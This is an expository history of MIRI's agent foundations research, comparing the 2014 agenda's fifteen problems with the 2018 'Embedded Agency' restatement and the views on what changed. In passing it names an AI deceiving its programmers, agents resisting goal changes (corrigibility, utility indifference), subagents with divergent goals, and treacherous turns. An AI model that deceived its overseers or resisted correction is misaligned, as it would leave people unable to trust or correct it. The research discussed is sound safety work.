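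The chess analogy is weakest on trust. Without the idea of a game tree, Poe would have had trouble both building a general chess program and justifying confidence in one. But Soares and Fallenstein accepted that people might build a superintelligent system out of heuristics they barely understood, and argued only that such a system was unlikely to be safe. Their argument therefore depends on theory being essential for trusting a system, even if people can build one without it. The history of chess provides little evidence about that case.

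### How they chose the problems

According to MIRI's essay, researchers found the problems by asking what they would still be unable to do if the task were far simpler, for instance if they had a computer the size of Jupiter and wanted only to make diamond.

Some hard tasks become easy under these conditions. One is answering questions about pictures, when an indestructible box displays both and scores the answers. A cut-down version of AIXI with enough computing power would learn to do this well. It would not need to inspect the programs that serve as its hypotheses, because each program's output includes the score. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the best plan might be to break it open and change the score.

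Making diamond stays hard even with unlimited computing power because of the problem of ontology identification. Nobody could write a program that finds the carbon atoms inside the agent's predictions. MIRI concluded that making diamond lacked a solution even in principle, while computer vision lacked only practical methods, and it chose to work on problems of the first kind.

*Unbounded analysis* describes several dangers of this way of working. Researchers can simplify away the difficulty they wanted to study. For example, they could let an agent exactly simulate the more intelligent successor it is designing, but then the agent has to be larger than its successor, and the problem of trusting something more intelligent has disappeared. Researchers can also hide the difficulty behind a symbol, like a chess theorist who gives each move an "ideal goodness" without specifying how to compute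 it. And since nobody can run the code, some mistakes will go unnoticed. As a remedy, the essay suggests asking whether one could write the program, given unlimited computing power to run it.

Soares and Fallenstein used four criteria to select problems for the agenda:

- Tractable: the problem is concrete, and people can make progress on it immediately. Most of the work of aligning a real system fails this test, because it can't begin without a design.
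- Uncrowded: few people are working on the problem, and ordinary AI research may not solve it. Soares and Fallenstein considered program verification, which proves that code does what it should, "absolutely crucial", but left it out because it already had an active research community.
- Focused: a solution would help people build aligned systems in particular, as opposed to intelligent systems in general.
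- Unsafe to delegate: people cannot leave the problem to an AI. A capable AI could improve computer vision, since better vision would help it with most goals. But if it had an incentive to deceive its programmers, they could not rely on it to make AI systems easier to correct.

The 2015 essay has only three filters: tractable, uncrowded and critical, where "critical" means unsafe to delegate. It no longer has a separate filter for focus on alignment. MIRI considered the filters largely uncontroversial, but expected more disagreement over whether asking about simplified tasks would produce problems whose solutions make AI safer.

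Because of these criteria, the agenda does not list everything Soares and Fallenstein thought alignment required. They called a solution to value learning "vital" but gave value specification half as many problems as reliable design, where they saw the most questions that people could already work on. A problem may be missing from the 2014 list because it failed a criterion, so its appearance in 2018 would not prove that it was new.

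### The list and its dependencies

The agenda has six research topics, four of them under highly reliable agent designs. Soares and Fallenstein labelled fourteen of the fifteen problems as technical and one, normative uncertainty, as philosophical.

| Heading and topic | Problem | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable design: realistic world-models | Naturalized induction | What learning problem does an agent face when its environment contains and computes it? |
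| | Ontology identification | How can one find the things a goal refers to inside a world-model? |
| Reliable design: decision theory | Theory of counterfactuals | How can one work out what would happen under each available action, and so find the best? |
| | Logical counterfactuals | If a fixed program chose differently from how it does choose, what would follow for other programs? |
| Reliable design: logical uncertainty | Impossible possibilities | How can a reasoner assign probabilities to logical claims when it can't see all their consequences? |
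| | Logical priors | What probabilities should it start from? |
| Reliable design: Vingean reflection | Vingean reflection | How can an agent reason about a more intelligent one without working out its every action? |
| | Löbian obstacle | How can an agent trust another that reasons as it does, without running into paradoxes of self-reference? |
| Error tolerance | Corrigibility | What kind of reasoning allows for the agent's own incompleteness and possible dangerous flaws? |
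| | Utility indifference | Can an agent switch goals on demand without an incentive to cause or prevent the switch? |
| | Domesticity | How can people safely give an agent an incentive to have little effect on the world? |
| Value specification | Multi-level world-models | How can an agent build a model with several levels of description, in which it can find what its goals refer to? |
| | Ambiguity identification | How can an agent detect what its training examples leave open? |
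| | Operator modelling | How can an agent model the people it serves and extract their preferences from the model? |
| | Normative uncertainty | What should one do when unsure what one ought to do? |

Soares and Fallenstein also indicated which problems depend on others:

- Naturalized induction and counterfactual reasoning both seem to need a theory of logical uncertainty.
- A general theory of counterfactuals seems to need logical counterfactuals. If a program faces an exact copy of itself, supposing that the program acts differently means supposing that the copy does too.
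- Learning values from labelled examples probably needs multi-level world-models, and those models must allow ontology identification.
- An agent that reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty would also reason well about its successors, so a full solution to logical uncertainty would cover Vingean reflection. Soares and Fallenstein still wanted to study Vingean reflection early, because it could show what logically uncertain reasoning has to achieve.

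Logical uncertainty is therefore connected to each of the other three topics under reliable design. Multi-level world-models and ontology identification are also linked, but they fall under different headings because the headings group problems by what a solution is for, not by subject. The difficulty of an agent being part of the world appears under all three headings. Under error tolerance, Soares and Fallenstein asked how to tell an agent not to affect the physical world when its own memory is physical. Under value specification, they wanted a model that could eventually represent the human operator as part of the larger world. Regrouping the fifteen problems by subject would therefore break up the three headings.

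### The objection that this is general AI theory

Some readers thought that decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded like general AI research, and expected an alignment agenda to focus more on constraining AI systems or teaching them values. Soares and Fallenstein raised this objection in the agenda itself and partly accepted it. A full description of naturalized induction might reveal good priors for any agent inside its world, and an ideal decision theory might give every designer something to approximate. Both results would also help people who only wanted a more capable machine.

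They replied that the theory would help alignment in particular, because a designer who has an exact account of good decision-making can check a practical heuristic against it instead of relying on intuition. They also doubted that others would develop the theory, because people who build AI might not need it. For example, they thought standard causal reasoning gave the wrong answer for a program playing against a copy of itself, but might still be good enough for a smarter-than-human system.

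This reply holds only if poorly understood heuristics are good enough for building a powerful system but not for trusting one. If builders needed the theory to make their systems powerful, they would have reason to develop it themselves and publishing it would speed them up, so the problems would be neither uncrowded nor focused. If people could trust a system on other grounds, safety would not depend on the theory. Soares and Fallenstein defended their position mainly by analogy and did not estimate how much more the theory would help alignment than AI in general.

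### Two versions of the agenda

*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) lists the same fifteen problems as its retitled version, in the same words apart from small differences in spelling and punctuation. The surrounding argument differs between the two versions.

| Subject | First version | Retitled version |
|---|---|---|
| Third heading | "The Value Learning Problem" | "Value Specification" |
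| Effect of the theory on designing aligned systems | "drastically easier" | "markedly easier" |
| What must come before application | "the theory" | "certain theoretical insights" |
| Arrival of AI at or above human level | clear, "barring catastrophe" | will happen if progress "continues unabated" |
| Criteria for choosing problems | in the closing discussion | in the introduction |

The new third heading fits the challenge better, since the challenge in both versions is to specify beneficial goals, and learning is only one way to do that. The other wording changes mostly weaken the claims. Saying that certain insights must come first allows some of the theory to come later, alongside practical work.

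In a short section of the first version called "What If This Work is Irrelevant?", Soares and Fallenstein answered that any work done in advance runs this risk, and that the real choice was between starting now and trying to produce all the theory at the last minute. In the retitled version they cut the section and admitted the risk in one sentence, judging that making no preparations would be more dangerous. They also removed a remark that waiting looked like a bias from fear of wasted effort.

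MIRI also cut an exchange about delegation. In the first version, MIRI asked why people shouldn't build a system that makes good enough decisions, restrict it to areas where they trust it, and have it develop a better decision theory. MIRI answered that people did not yet know enough to justify confidence even in this indirect plan. The retitled version keeps only the general point that delegating a crucial task is risky until people understand exactly what the task is.

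Some of the wording changed before the title did. A copy of the paper under its first title already has "important" where MIRI's quotation at the release had "necessary". The first title was still in use in March 2015, when the Future of Life Institute published *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (Soares 2015). Soares and Fallenstein were therefore moderating their case for theory before the 2018 restatement, but they left the problems and the links between them unchanged.

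## How the 2018 restatement came about and how it is organised

Soares and Fallenstein's three headings formed a single agenda for about a year and a half. In 2016 MIRI researchers moved two of them into a second agenda, on machine learning. In 2017 Garrabrant sorted the topics of both agendas into the four subproblems that "Embedded Agency" made known about a year later.

### The machine learning agenda of 2016

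The 2014 agenda was neutral about when advanced AI would arrive and how it would work. In May 2016 MIRI announced a programme for the narrower case in which methods similar to then-current machine learning turn out to be enough for general intelligence (MIRI, 2016). Jessica Taylor led it. She, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch made up half of MIRI's team, and they planned to spend most of their time on it for at least a year. They were mainly interested in systems that carry out limited tasks on instruction, rather than ones that try to improve the world on a large scale.

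Two months later, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues set out eight topics in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, ranging from systems that detect when their training examples leave a question open to systems that pursue a goal "without trying too hard". They took their framework from two of the 2014 headings, value specification and error tolerance. Value specification meant making it easier to express what people intend as an objective function, the quantity a learning system is designed to maximise. Error tolerance meant designing systems that avoid large side effects and bad incentives even when the objective function is somewhat wrong. They treated highly reliable agent designs as a separate research programme and left it to the 2014 agenda.

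Taylor and colleagues assigned some topics to both headings. They thought the line between the two could be blurry, because people also value protection from their own programmers' mistakes. For example, they described ambiguity identification as a value specification problem in the 2014 agenda, but the chart accompanying MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the announcement of the second agenda, lists it under error tolerance.

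The new agenda also split the staff into two groups. In an August strategy update (MIRI, 2016), Soares expected Taylor, LaVictoire, Critch and two others to work on error tolerance and value specification. He expected Fallenstein, Demski, Garrabrant and three others to work on logical uncertainty, naturalized induction and decision theory. Demski and Garrabrant, who restated the whole agenda two years later, were thus both in the group expected to work on reliable design.

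Work on the machine learning topics went slowly. In a personal statement, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, Taylor reported one concrete line of thought, about ambiguity identification, which she had come to regard as a probable dead end. She mainly blamed the difficulty of the problems and the way she had chosen them. Researchers had formulated the agent foundations problems with a strong intuition that solutions existed, whereas she had included problems because they seemed important and because existing methods had flaws that might be fixable. For example, she was not sure that the problem of giving a system goals about its environment, instead of its own sensor readings, had a recognisable mathematical statement. This made it hard to know what would count as a solution. She added that although she was officially the lead, she had mostly done other things, including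 logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims.

MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that Taylor and LaVictoire had left and that Demski and three others had joined as full-time researchers. According to Issawiki's *Agent foundations* entry, MIRI cancelled the machine learning agenda when Taylor and LaVictoire left. MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) reports only that MIRI had reduced its focus on the agenda because the problems looked less tractable than its other work, and that its researchers still returned to them regularly. Taylor's statement suggests that the work had largely stalled before anyone left. Either way, the researchers on the agenda had moved on to other projects, and error tolerance and value specification no longer had an active programme of their own.

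### Naturalized agency and the plan of March 2018

By April 2017 Taylor, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat were studying how a prediction method such as Solomonoff induction could give rise to subagents with their own goals, a problem that neither agenda covered. MIRI said in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) that this work fitted none of the 2014 categories particularly well, although naturalized induction came closest.

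Later that year Garrabrant divided MIRI's recent work on agent foundations into four categories: decision theory, naturalized world-models, subagent avoidance and robust delegation. MIRI (2017) published these categories in a December fundraising post. There MIRI called the general subject "naturalized agency" but also described agents as "embedded in their environment", so the later change of name did not bring in a new idea.

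The reasons MIRI gave for the four categories changed. In the December post, three of the categories follow from the lack of a sharp boundary between agent and environment. The post justifies robust delegation separately, on the grounds that anyone who hands a task to another agent needs to be able to trust that agent. MIRI placed value learning and most of the 2016 agenda in this category. Demski and Garrabrant derived all four categories from the agent's place in the world only later, after the grouping had been published.

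Garrabrant's plan for the following year, MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), appeared in March. It sorts all of MIRI's alignment research into five categories:

- Embedded world-models: how to model a large, complex world that has no sharp boundary with the agent. This category took in logical uncertainty and naturalized induction.
- Decision theory: how to model the consequences of different possible decisions.
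- Robust delegation: how to build highly capable agents that people can trust with a task. Most of the work under Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value learning moved here.
- Subsystem alignment: how to keep the parts of an AI system from working at cross purposes.
- Other: everything else, including any progress on the 2016 agenda that was closer to machine learning than to agent foundations.

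On 23 November 2018 MIRI changed the first name on the plan's list from "naturalized world-models" to "embedded world-models", to match the newly published "Embedded Agency". The note about the edit lists no other change, so "subsystem alignment" had probably replaced "subagent avoidance" by March. MIRI seems to have edited the December fundraising post too. The copy on the EA Forum has "subagent avoidance", while the copy on MIRI's website (2017) has "subsystem alignment" but keeps "naturalized world-models".

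Garrabrant also took over from Soares the task of predicting progress, on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). The scores depend mainly on the year's most important result. He predicted 3 for world-models and decision theory in 2018, and 2 for each of the other three categories. MIRI published the earlier scores in both the old and the new categories. In this table, the first number is the prediction and the second is MIRI's later judgement.

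| Category | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction (new name: embedded world-models) | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 |
| Decision theory | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 | 2 |
| Error tolerance | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 |
| Value specification | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 1 |
| Robust delegation (replaces the three rows above) | 3 → 3 | 3 → 4 | 1 → 4 | 2 |
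| Subsystem alignment | – | – | – | 2 |
| Other | – | – | – | 2 |

Every score for robust delegation equals the highest of the three scores it replaces. For 2016, Soares had expected little progress on Vingean reflection and modest progress on the other two topics, but the opposite happened. The combined scores, 3 predicted and 4 achieved, make his forecast look nearly right, as MIRI pointed out. They also make it look as if error tolerance and value specification had progressed more than they had. Neither had scored above 2 in three years, and both of the 4s for robust delegation come from Vingean reflection.

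### Four features and four subproblems

In *Embedded Agents*, Demski and Garrabrant reached the four subproblems by comparing Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, with Emmy, who lives in the world she acts on. Alexei can take four things for granted that Emmy can't.

Alexei's game turns button presses into images in a fixed way, so he can compare the scores that different presses would produce and pick the highest, as AIXI does with its arg max. Emmy will take only one action, and that action is part of her world, so it is unclear what "the result of the other action" refers to. Demski and Garrabrant use "decision theory" to mean the problem of how an agent can choose well without clearly defined inputs and outputs.

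Alexei may not know which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows exactly what each input would do. Emmy cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about her world, so she needs a way to learn other than the standard Bayesian one. The subproblem of embedded world-models is to find models that fit inside the agent and are still good enough to use.

Emmy, unlike Alexei, can improve her own brain, so she has to make sure that her more intelligent self will still pursue her original goals. Demski and Garrabrant treated this as a case of robust delegation, in which an agent creates a more intelligent successor to help with its goals. A person who builds a powerful AI tool is in the same position. All the power lies in one sense with the first agent, because it decides what the successor will be like, and in another with the successor, because it is much more intelligent.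 Robust delegation therefore put Vingean reflection under the same heading as corrigibility and value learning, which the 2014 agenda had placed under error tolerance and value specification respectively.

Finally, Alexei can treat himself as an indivisible atom, while Emmy is made of parts. While solving a problem, she may start a process, perhaps unintentionally, that searches for solutions on its own and may have different goals from hers. Subsystem alignment is the problem of avoiding such processes or keeping them weak, contained or in agreement with the whole agent.

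The match between features and subproblems is loose, and Demski and Garrabrant claimed only that the features "inspire" the division. The problem of value learning, for instance, also arises for agents that are not embedded. If a friend asked Alexei to play on her behalf, he would have to find out what she wanted from the game, even though he is outside it. An agent in the same world as the friend has a harder task, because it can influence what she says she wants.

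### Why the four are not a partition

The four features depend on one another, so Demski and Garrabrant denied that their list divides the difficulties into distinct groups that researchers could solve separately. Emmy, for example, can improve herself only because she is made of parts that she can change.

They also connected the size of the world to the agent's inputs and outputs. A world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, and an agent with copies no longer has clean inputs and outputs. They mention the twin prisoner's dilemma, and a version of it shows why. Suppose Emmy's world contains a second robot that runs the same program and has had the same experiences. The robots are in separate rooms, and each must either share or grab. If both share, each gets 3 points. If both grab, each gets 1. If only one grabs, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

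1. Emmy first reasons as Alexei would. Her action goes into the world, points come out, and everything else, including the other robot's action, stays fixed.
2. If the other robot shares, grabbing earns her 5 points and sharing earns 3. If the other robot grabs, grabbing earns 1 and sharing earns 0. Grabbing therefore looks better in both cases.
3. But the other robot runs the same program on the same information, so it does whatever Emmy does. The only possible results are 3 points each and 1 point each.
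4. If Emmy counts the other robot's action as a consequence of her own choice, sharing is better.

No signal passes between the rooms, so a complete list of what enters and leaves Emmy's body would not include the link between the robots. Demski and Garrabrant observed that whether she controls one robot or both depends on where one draws the boundary around her. Alexei never has this difficulty, because every game he plays is smaller than he is and so cannot contain another Alexei. This problem in decision theory arises from the size of the world, which was also the starting point for embedded world-models.

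In the 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein linked particular problems to one another, which suggests an order of work. Demski and Garrabrant instead linked features of the agent's situation. These links don't suggest where to start, but they imply that a solution to one subproblem may fail if it assumes that another doesn't arise. For example, a theory of how small agents model large worlds would be incomplete if it gave the agent fixed inputs and outputs.

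### What Demski and Garrabrant added later

The four features, the four subproblems and the main open problems listed in the introduction are the same in the February 2019 article and the current text, but much of the explanation around them is newer. Demski and Garrabrant posted *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), the last of the four instalments on the subproblems, on 6 November 2018. They later added to the series a section on self-reference, which the February 2019 article already contains, and slightly expanded the discussion of logical uncertainty and the opening of robust delegation.

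The largest revision came in August 2020. Demski, who wrote the new material, felt that the old version had often "gestured at an idea" without going far enough to explain it. *Updates and additions to “Embedded Agency”* lists the changes, including these:

- Decision theory: two topics that had received a few sentences each now have full sections. One is ε-exploration, in which an agent occasionally acts at random to learn what its other actions would do. The other is Newcomblike problems, in which the world contains copies or reliable predictions of the agent.
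- Embedded world-models: the introduction to logical uncertainty is longer, and the discussion of reflective oracles has more background.
- Robust delegation: there is much more on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once someone optimises for it. Demski also withdrew a claim that Bayesian estimates were "the end of the story" for one form of the law, and added a mention of operator modelling.
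- Subsystem alignment: a new section covers treacherous turns, in which a system behaves well only until it has the opportunity to do otherwise. The term "mesa-optimizers" replaces "optimization daemons" and "inner optimizers", to match the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*.

Operator modelling is one of the fifteen problems from 2014, so someone who reads only the current text could wrongly conclude that Demski and Garrabrant carried it over by name in 2018.

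The wording on a page can be newer than the page's date. MIRI's *Robust Delegation* (2018) is dated 4 November 2018, but its three named examples of delegation, which include AI alignment and an agent's trust in its future selves, come from the 2020 revision. The idea behind them appears earlier, in the article of February 2019, which mentions an agent that learns over time, one that significantly improves itself and one that builds a powerful tool.

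Summaries of the revision can make older material look new. MIRI's *September 2020 Newsletter* (2020) lists Newcomblike problems and reflective oracles among the "new discussions", although earlier versions had covered both more briefly. For most questions about the contents of the original restatement, the February 2019 article is a safer guide than the current text or the announcements.

At least one revision changed an argument as well as its presentation. Part of the case for a new decision theory is that an agent may know what it will do before it acts, which makes it hard to reason about the alternatives. In February 2019, Demski and Garrabrant suggested that this might happen when an agent plans ahead or reasons about other players in a game. In 2020 they argued more generally that a sufficiently intelligent agent with access to its source code can always deduce how it would behave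 in a given situation.

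## Three views of what changed

The 2020 revision kept the four subproblems. There are three views of how they relate to the fifteen problems of 2014: the problems are the same, the set of problems changed, or the purpose of working on them changed. Most people who have expressed a view worked at MIRI. They usually did so in a sentence or two while explaining something else, and some of their remarks support more than one view.

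### The same problems in a new arrangement

Demski and Garrabrant hold this view of their own work. Garrabrant put it most strongly in a comment under *Embedded Agents*, after a reader asked what percentage of the alignment problem embedded agency represents. He replied that MIRI had previously presented the problems as a collection of things it wished it understood about aligning AI, which made them look independent, while the new series presented nearly all of them as parts of one mystery. He thought the problems were the same because in both cases people had found them by looking for unsolved mysteries related to AI.

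Demski and Garrabrant were more cautious in the 2019 article. They wrote that the two sets of problems "overlap" and that both came from considering which aspects of real-world optimisation seemed most confusing. The 2018 afterword contains nothing about refactoring, so they added this comparison after the series came out.

The best argument for this view is that the two lists have a common origin. If both came from one question, their headings may only be different ways of describing the answers. But Soares and Fallenstein also filtered their list by four criteria. Researchers who started from the same confusions in 2018, but used different criteria or none, could have ended up with a different list.

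Soares also described the research as continuous. In *2018 update our new research directions* (Soares, 2018), published two weeks after the afterword, he wrote that better understanding embedded agency had been one of MIRI's main research priorities since 2014. His definition of embedded agency included all four features from the new series, even the risk that an agent's parts work against each other. Several staff members wrote the post together and Soares endorsed it, so it represents MIRI's position as well as his own. The post is weaker evidence about the agenda itself, because it describes the years after the agenda came out and uses terms that MIRI had only just adopted.

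Outsiders have treated the two texts as one programme. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) takes its name for the programme from the first heading of the 2014 agenda, but includes the 2018 topics of robust delegation and subsystem alignment. It also quotes a 2021 description by Bensinger, in which the problems of highly reliable agent design share the theme of an agent embedded in its environment. By then people were using the 2014 name for the 2018 set of topics. Rice and Manheim were asking how such research might make AI safer, and did not compare the two lists.

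### A changed set of problems

Bensinger is also the main source for the view that the set of problems changed. While clarifying what he meant by "agent foundations", he distinguished work on the original agenda from work on the confusions in "Embedded Agency". He described those confusions as mostly the same as the original problems, plus subsystem alignment, and mentioned no removals. He wasn't arguing for any view of what changed, and his description can equally support the view that little did.

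The texts themselves support a stronger case than the one Bensinger made. None of the three old headings survives by name, but most of the topics under the first are easy to recognise. Decision theory kept its title, realistic world-models became embedded world-models, and logical uncertainty was folded into that section. The other two headings, error tolerance and value specification, no longer have their own sections.

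Those two headings covered seven of the fifteen problems. In the article's lists of open problems, Demski and Garrabrant named only two of the seven, corrigibility and multi-level modelling, and left out utility indifference, domesticity, ambiguity identification, operator modelling and normative uncertainty. An unlisted problem may still be covered by a listed one. Operator modelling, for example, could be part of value learning, which they did list. But anyone who believes that the set stayed the same has to show where each of the five is covered.

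The lists also contain new entries besides subsystem alignment. Demski and Garrabrant included Goodhart's law and informed oversight (the problem of giving an overseer enough information to evaluate what an AI system does) under robust delegation, and extortion under decision theory. None of these was among the fifteen named problems.

MIRI's March 2018 plan also leaves open the possibility that some problems were lost. MIRI wrote that robust delegation took in "most of the problems we're working on" in three older categories, so some may not have moved, and the statement doesn't cover problems that nobody was working on at the time. Neither the plan nor Bensinger's description includes a decision to drop anything. The claim that problems disappeared therefore rests on the texts, and it could be true even if no one at MIRI intended to drop them.

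### A changed purpose

Soares and Fallenstein based their headings on three challenges people would have to meet to make advanced AI beneficial. Demski and Garrabrant began with an agent they did not understand. They wrote that they had been treating their research directions as an "intellectual puzzle". They compared this kind of work to science, and most other alignment research to engineering.

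*Embedded Curiosities*, the afterword to *Embedded Agency*, gives two reasons for moving from a practical framing to one based on curiosity. First, the practical framing had misled readers into connecting each problem directly to a particular way for AI to fail. The afterword describes a less direct worry, that developers would build powerful systems while still using the wrong basic concepts. It denies expecting future systems to fail by being "too Bayesian", or expecting anyone to write them in second-order logic. Second, curiosity encourages people to recheck their assumptions, while someone who thinks only about practical impact may rely on shaky premises to reach a conclusion sooner.

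Garrabrant described the difference as one of method. He wrote that most alignment researchers reason backwards, making a plan for safe AI, looking for what is wrong with it and trying to fix that. He wanted to reason forwards, collecting insights until the whole problem looked easier. He illustrated this with a story by Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher. Garrabrant had once given Hubinger a puzzle about getting a fixed number of very simple robots through any maze, when the robots can communicate only near one another. Hubinger proposed a solution, looked for a maze that defeated it, fixed the solution and repeated the process. Garrabrant preferred to prove whatever he could about the robots until he had a proven solution.

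Garrabrant thought the story did not quite capture his approach, but he concluded from the distinction that forward research is more likely to help if advanced AI is a long way off, and more likely to remain useful after a large shift in the field. When the reader asked what the other main parts of the alignment problem were, Garrabrant said he was trying to find out. The 2014 agenda, by contrast, began by naming the main parts.

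This is good evidence that the framing changed, but Demski and Garrabrant did not say they had stopped working for the sake of alignment. They wrote in the afterword that "Intellectual curiosity isn't the ultimate reason we privilege these research directions", and that concern about AI motivated most people working on such problems. In a 2018 statement that Rice and Manheim quoted, Demski said he worked on agent foundations both because he was still confused about something and because AI safety work seemed fairly hopeless while people remained so confused about intelligence and agency.

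Garrabrant had a further reason for leaving out the practical benefits for AI. He wrote that he avoided discussing how much of each approach people needed wherever he might seem to be justifying his own research, because others might take his words as an official statement from the leader of the agent foundations team.

The belief that the benefits would be indirect also predated the series. In 2017 Soares wrote that he expected work on the problems of highly reliable agent design to help "in a gestalt way" with many kinds of failure. For example, a basic understanding of counterfactual reasoning would help people understand the first general AI systems, which would leave them better placed to deal with deception or unstable goals. In his 2018 update, Soares called the aim "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He gave the example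 of infinity. In 1700 even the best mathematicians could not have explained coherently why 8 plus infinity is still infinity, or what happens when infinity is subtracted from both sides of that equation. Later mathematicians developed concepts that a student can now learn.

People who agree that the research is for alignment can still disagree about how it would help. Rice and Manheim separated four justifications:

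- Incidental utility: the research improves understanding of some topics relevant to safety, whether or not it deserves priority over other approaches.
- Deconfusion: people have no hope of aligning advanced AI until they are less confused about agency, but even an imprecise theory might be enough.
- Precise specification: people need a theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up.
- Prediction: people need a theory exact enough to predict roughly what any given agent will do, including one that they did not design and cannot read.

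They expressed the difference between the last two in logical notation. Let *P*(*x*) mean that people can understand and predict AI system *x* in a satisfying way. Precise specification requires a theory that makes this true of at least one advanced system, while prediction requires it for every system:

$$\exists x\,P(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall x\,P(x)$$

The four justifications don't divide neatly between the two texts. Rice and Manheim found statements from MIRI supporting deconfusion both before and after the restatement, and a 2020 remark by Demski that he expected people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up. They also found that defenders of the research had sometimes used more than one justification or left it unclear which they meant. It is therefore hard to find a single date when one purpose replaced another.

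### Garrabrant's three eras

Garrabrant later discussed MIRI's purpose with John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who was working towards a general theory of agents. Wentworth had argued that most of MIRI's past work started from the question of how to build an AI with particular properties, such as stable goals, and that understanding agents in general was secondary. He gave the example of MIRI's work on agents that choose actions by proving theorems about their consequences, and wrote that nobody who wanted to understand how an *E. coli* bacterium makes decisions would start with that work.

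Garrabrant disagreed. He divided MIRI's work on agent foundations into three eras, each named after a researcher: Eliezer Yudkowsky's from 2001 to 2013, Benya Fallenstein's from 2014 to 2016, and his own from 2017. The people changed almost completely each time, but he believed that all of them had pursued roughly the same thing, an understanding of agency in general. He thought this was because agency is a natural subject that different people arrive at independently, not because one group had passed the aim on to the next.

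He explained the theorem-proving agents in the same way. MIRI's researchers could prove things about these agents, so they used them even though real agents look very different. He argued that a group interested only in one kind of AI would have rejected such an unrealistic model, and that the researchers' willingness to use it showed how little they cared what an agent was made of.

In the same discussion, Garrabrant said he believed that "Embedded Agency" had not mentioned AI before he went through it with Bensinger as editor. The published article begins with someone who wants to design an AI system. Garrabrant was arguing that the purpose had not changed by 2018, though out of context his remark looks like strong evidence that it had. He thought that MIRI's papers had always been more about AI than the ideas behind them were, and that this bias had weakened as the research gained stable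 funding and the alignment field as a whole depended less on it. If he is right, the early draft was closer than the published article to what MIRI's researchers had been thinking all along.

Garrabrant's account of how he wrote the series supports this only in part. He started with the problems MIRI was already working on, mostly from Fallenstein's era, and looked for the central reason someone would be interested in them. He compared this to inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. He believed he had described an existing pattern rather than invented one. Yet different goals can explain the same behaviour, and a reason that fits a list of problems may not be why people wrote the list. Garrabrant could rely on introspection for his own era, but he acknowledged that his account of Fallenstein's era, which produced the 2014 agenda, was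 the hardest of the three to defend.

Wentworth then agreed that some vision of a general theory had guided all three eras, but did not agree that developing the theory had been the main objective for most of that time. He thought "Embedded Agency" came closer to that than the earlier work they were discussing, but that even there Garrabrant had started from MIRI's existing problems, while someone aiming directly at a general theory would have started from every agent-like system they could think of. Garrabrant accepted that the emphasis had moved from reflection (agents reasoning about themselves) in 2014 to embeddedness and then to abstraction. He regarded the three as closely connected, and Wentworth said this sounded right. Their exchange fits a gradual change of emphasis better than a new purpose adopted in 2018.

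### Where the views conflict

These views are largely compatible. If eleven of fifteen problems carried over and one was added, one could fairly call the result largely a refactoring and also say that the set had changed. Someone can also work on an old problem for a new reason. In his comment under *Embedded Agents*, Garrabrant claims both that the problems are the same and that curiosity now unites them. Even a pure rearrangement could affect research. One MIRI staff member suggested that the shared theme might make the problems easier, since a single deep insight into embedded reasoning could remove several obstacles at once.

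The views do conflict on four points:

1. Whether moving a problem changes what would solve it. Suppose someone found a way to keep an AI open to correction that worked only when the people correcting it were human. That could satisfy Soares and Fallenstein, who were concerned with human programmers. Demski and Garrabrant wanted to understand delegation in general, including an agent that improves itself, so for them it would be a partial solution. The conditions for solving naturalized induction did change. If the same is true of many other problems, the two lists share more names than content.

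2. Whether researchers abandoned the missing problems or worked on them elsewhere. The 2016 machine learning agenda took up error tolerance and value specification, and Taylor and colleagues noted that many of its topics already interested the wider machine learning community. Under the 2014 rule that problems should be uncrowded, outside interest would be a reason to take a problem off the list without considering it any less important. Recent inactivity at MIRI is poor evidence either way, because by 2024 it had moved away from agent foundations as a whole, as *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) records.

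3. Whether subsystem alignment was already implicit in 2014. Soares included it among the problems that MIRI had stated early, next to corrigibility and the Löbian obstacle, but he gave no date for it. MIRI called it a new category in March 2018. Both can be right if people at MIRI had discussed the problem before it had a heading. To show that the list itself did not grow, however, one would need to show that solving one of the original fifteen problems required solving this one too.

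4. Whether a new motive changes the research. A curious researcher and one who wants safe AI might both choose to study logical uncertainty, and might do the same work for years. They could still part over when to stop, since a rough theory may be enough to remove a confusion but not to build a system that people can trust. They could also part over what to study next. Reasoning backwards from a plan for safe AI leads to whatever is wrong with the plan, while reasoning forwards from a confusion may lead to a subject that no plan mentions.

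## Problems that were kept: counterfactuals, logical uncertainty and self-trust

The view that only the arrangement changed is most plausible for logical counterfactuals, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection, which have the same names in both texts. The shared names are weak evidence, since naturalized induction also kept its name while the conditions for solving it changed. The view depends on whether a solution had to meet the same requirements in both texts, and whether results from the years in between had changed the question.

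### From an exact copy to a five-dollar bill

In the 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein wanted a way to find an agent's best action by comparing what would happen if it took each available action. But a deterministic agent in a deterministic world takes only one action. Evaluating any other action requires supposing that a fixed algorithm outputs something it does not, which is called a logical counterfactual.

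Soares and Fallenstein's example was a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, where the two moves can't differ, as in Emmy's game with the second robot. They wanted a theory that respected this constraint, and they asked how far it extends, for example to an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language or does the same thing only 98% of the time.

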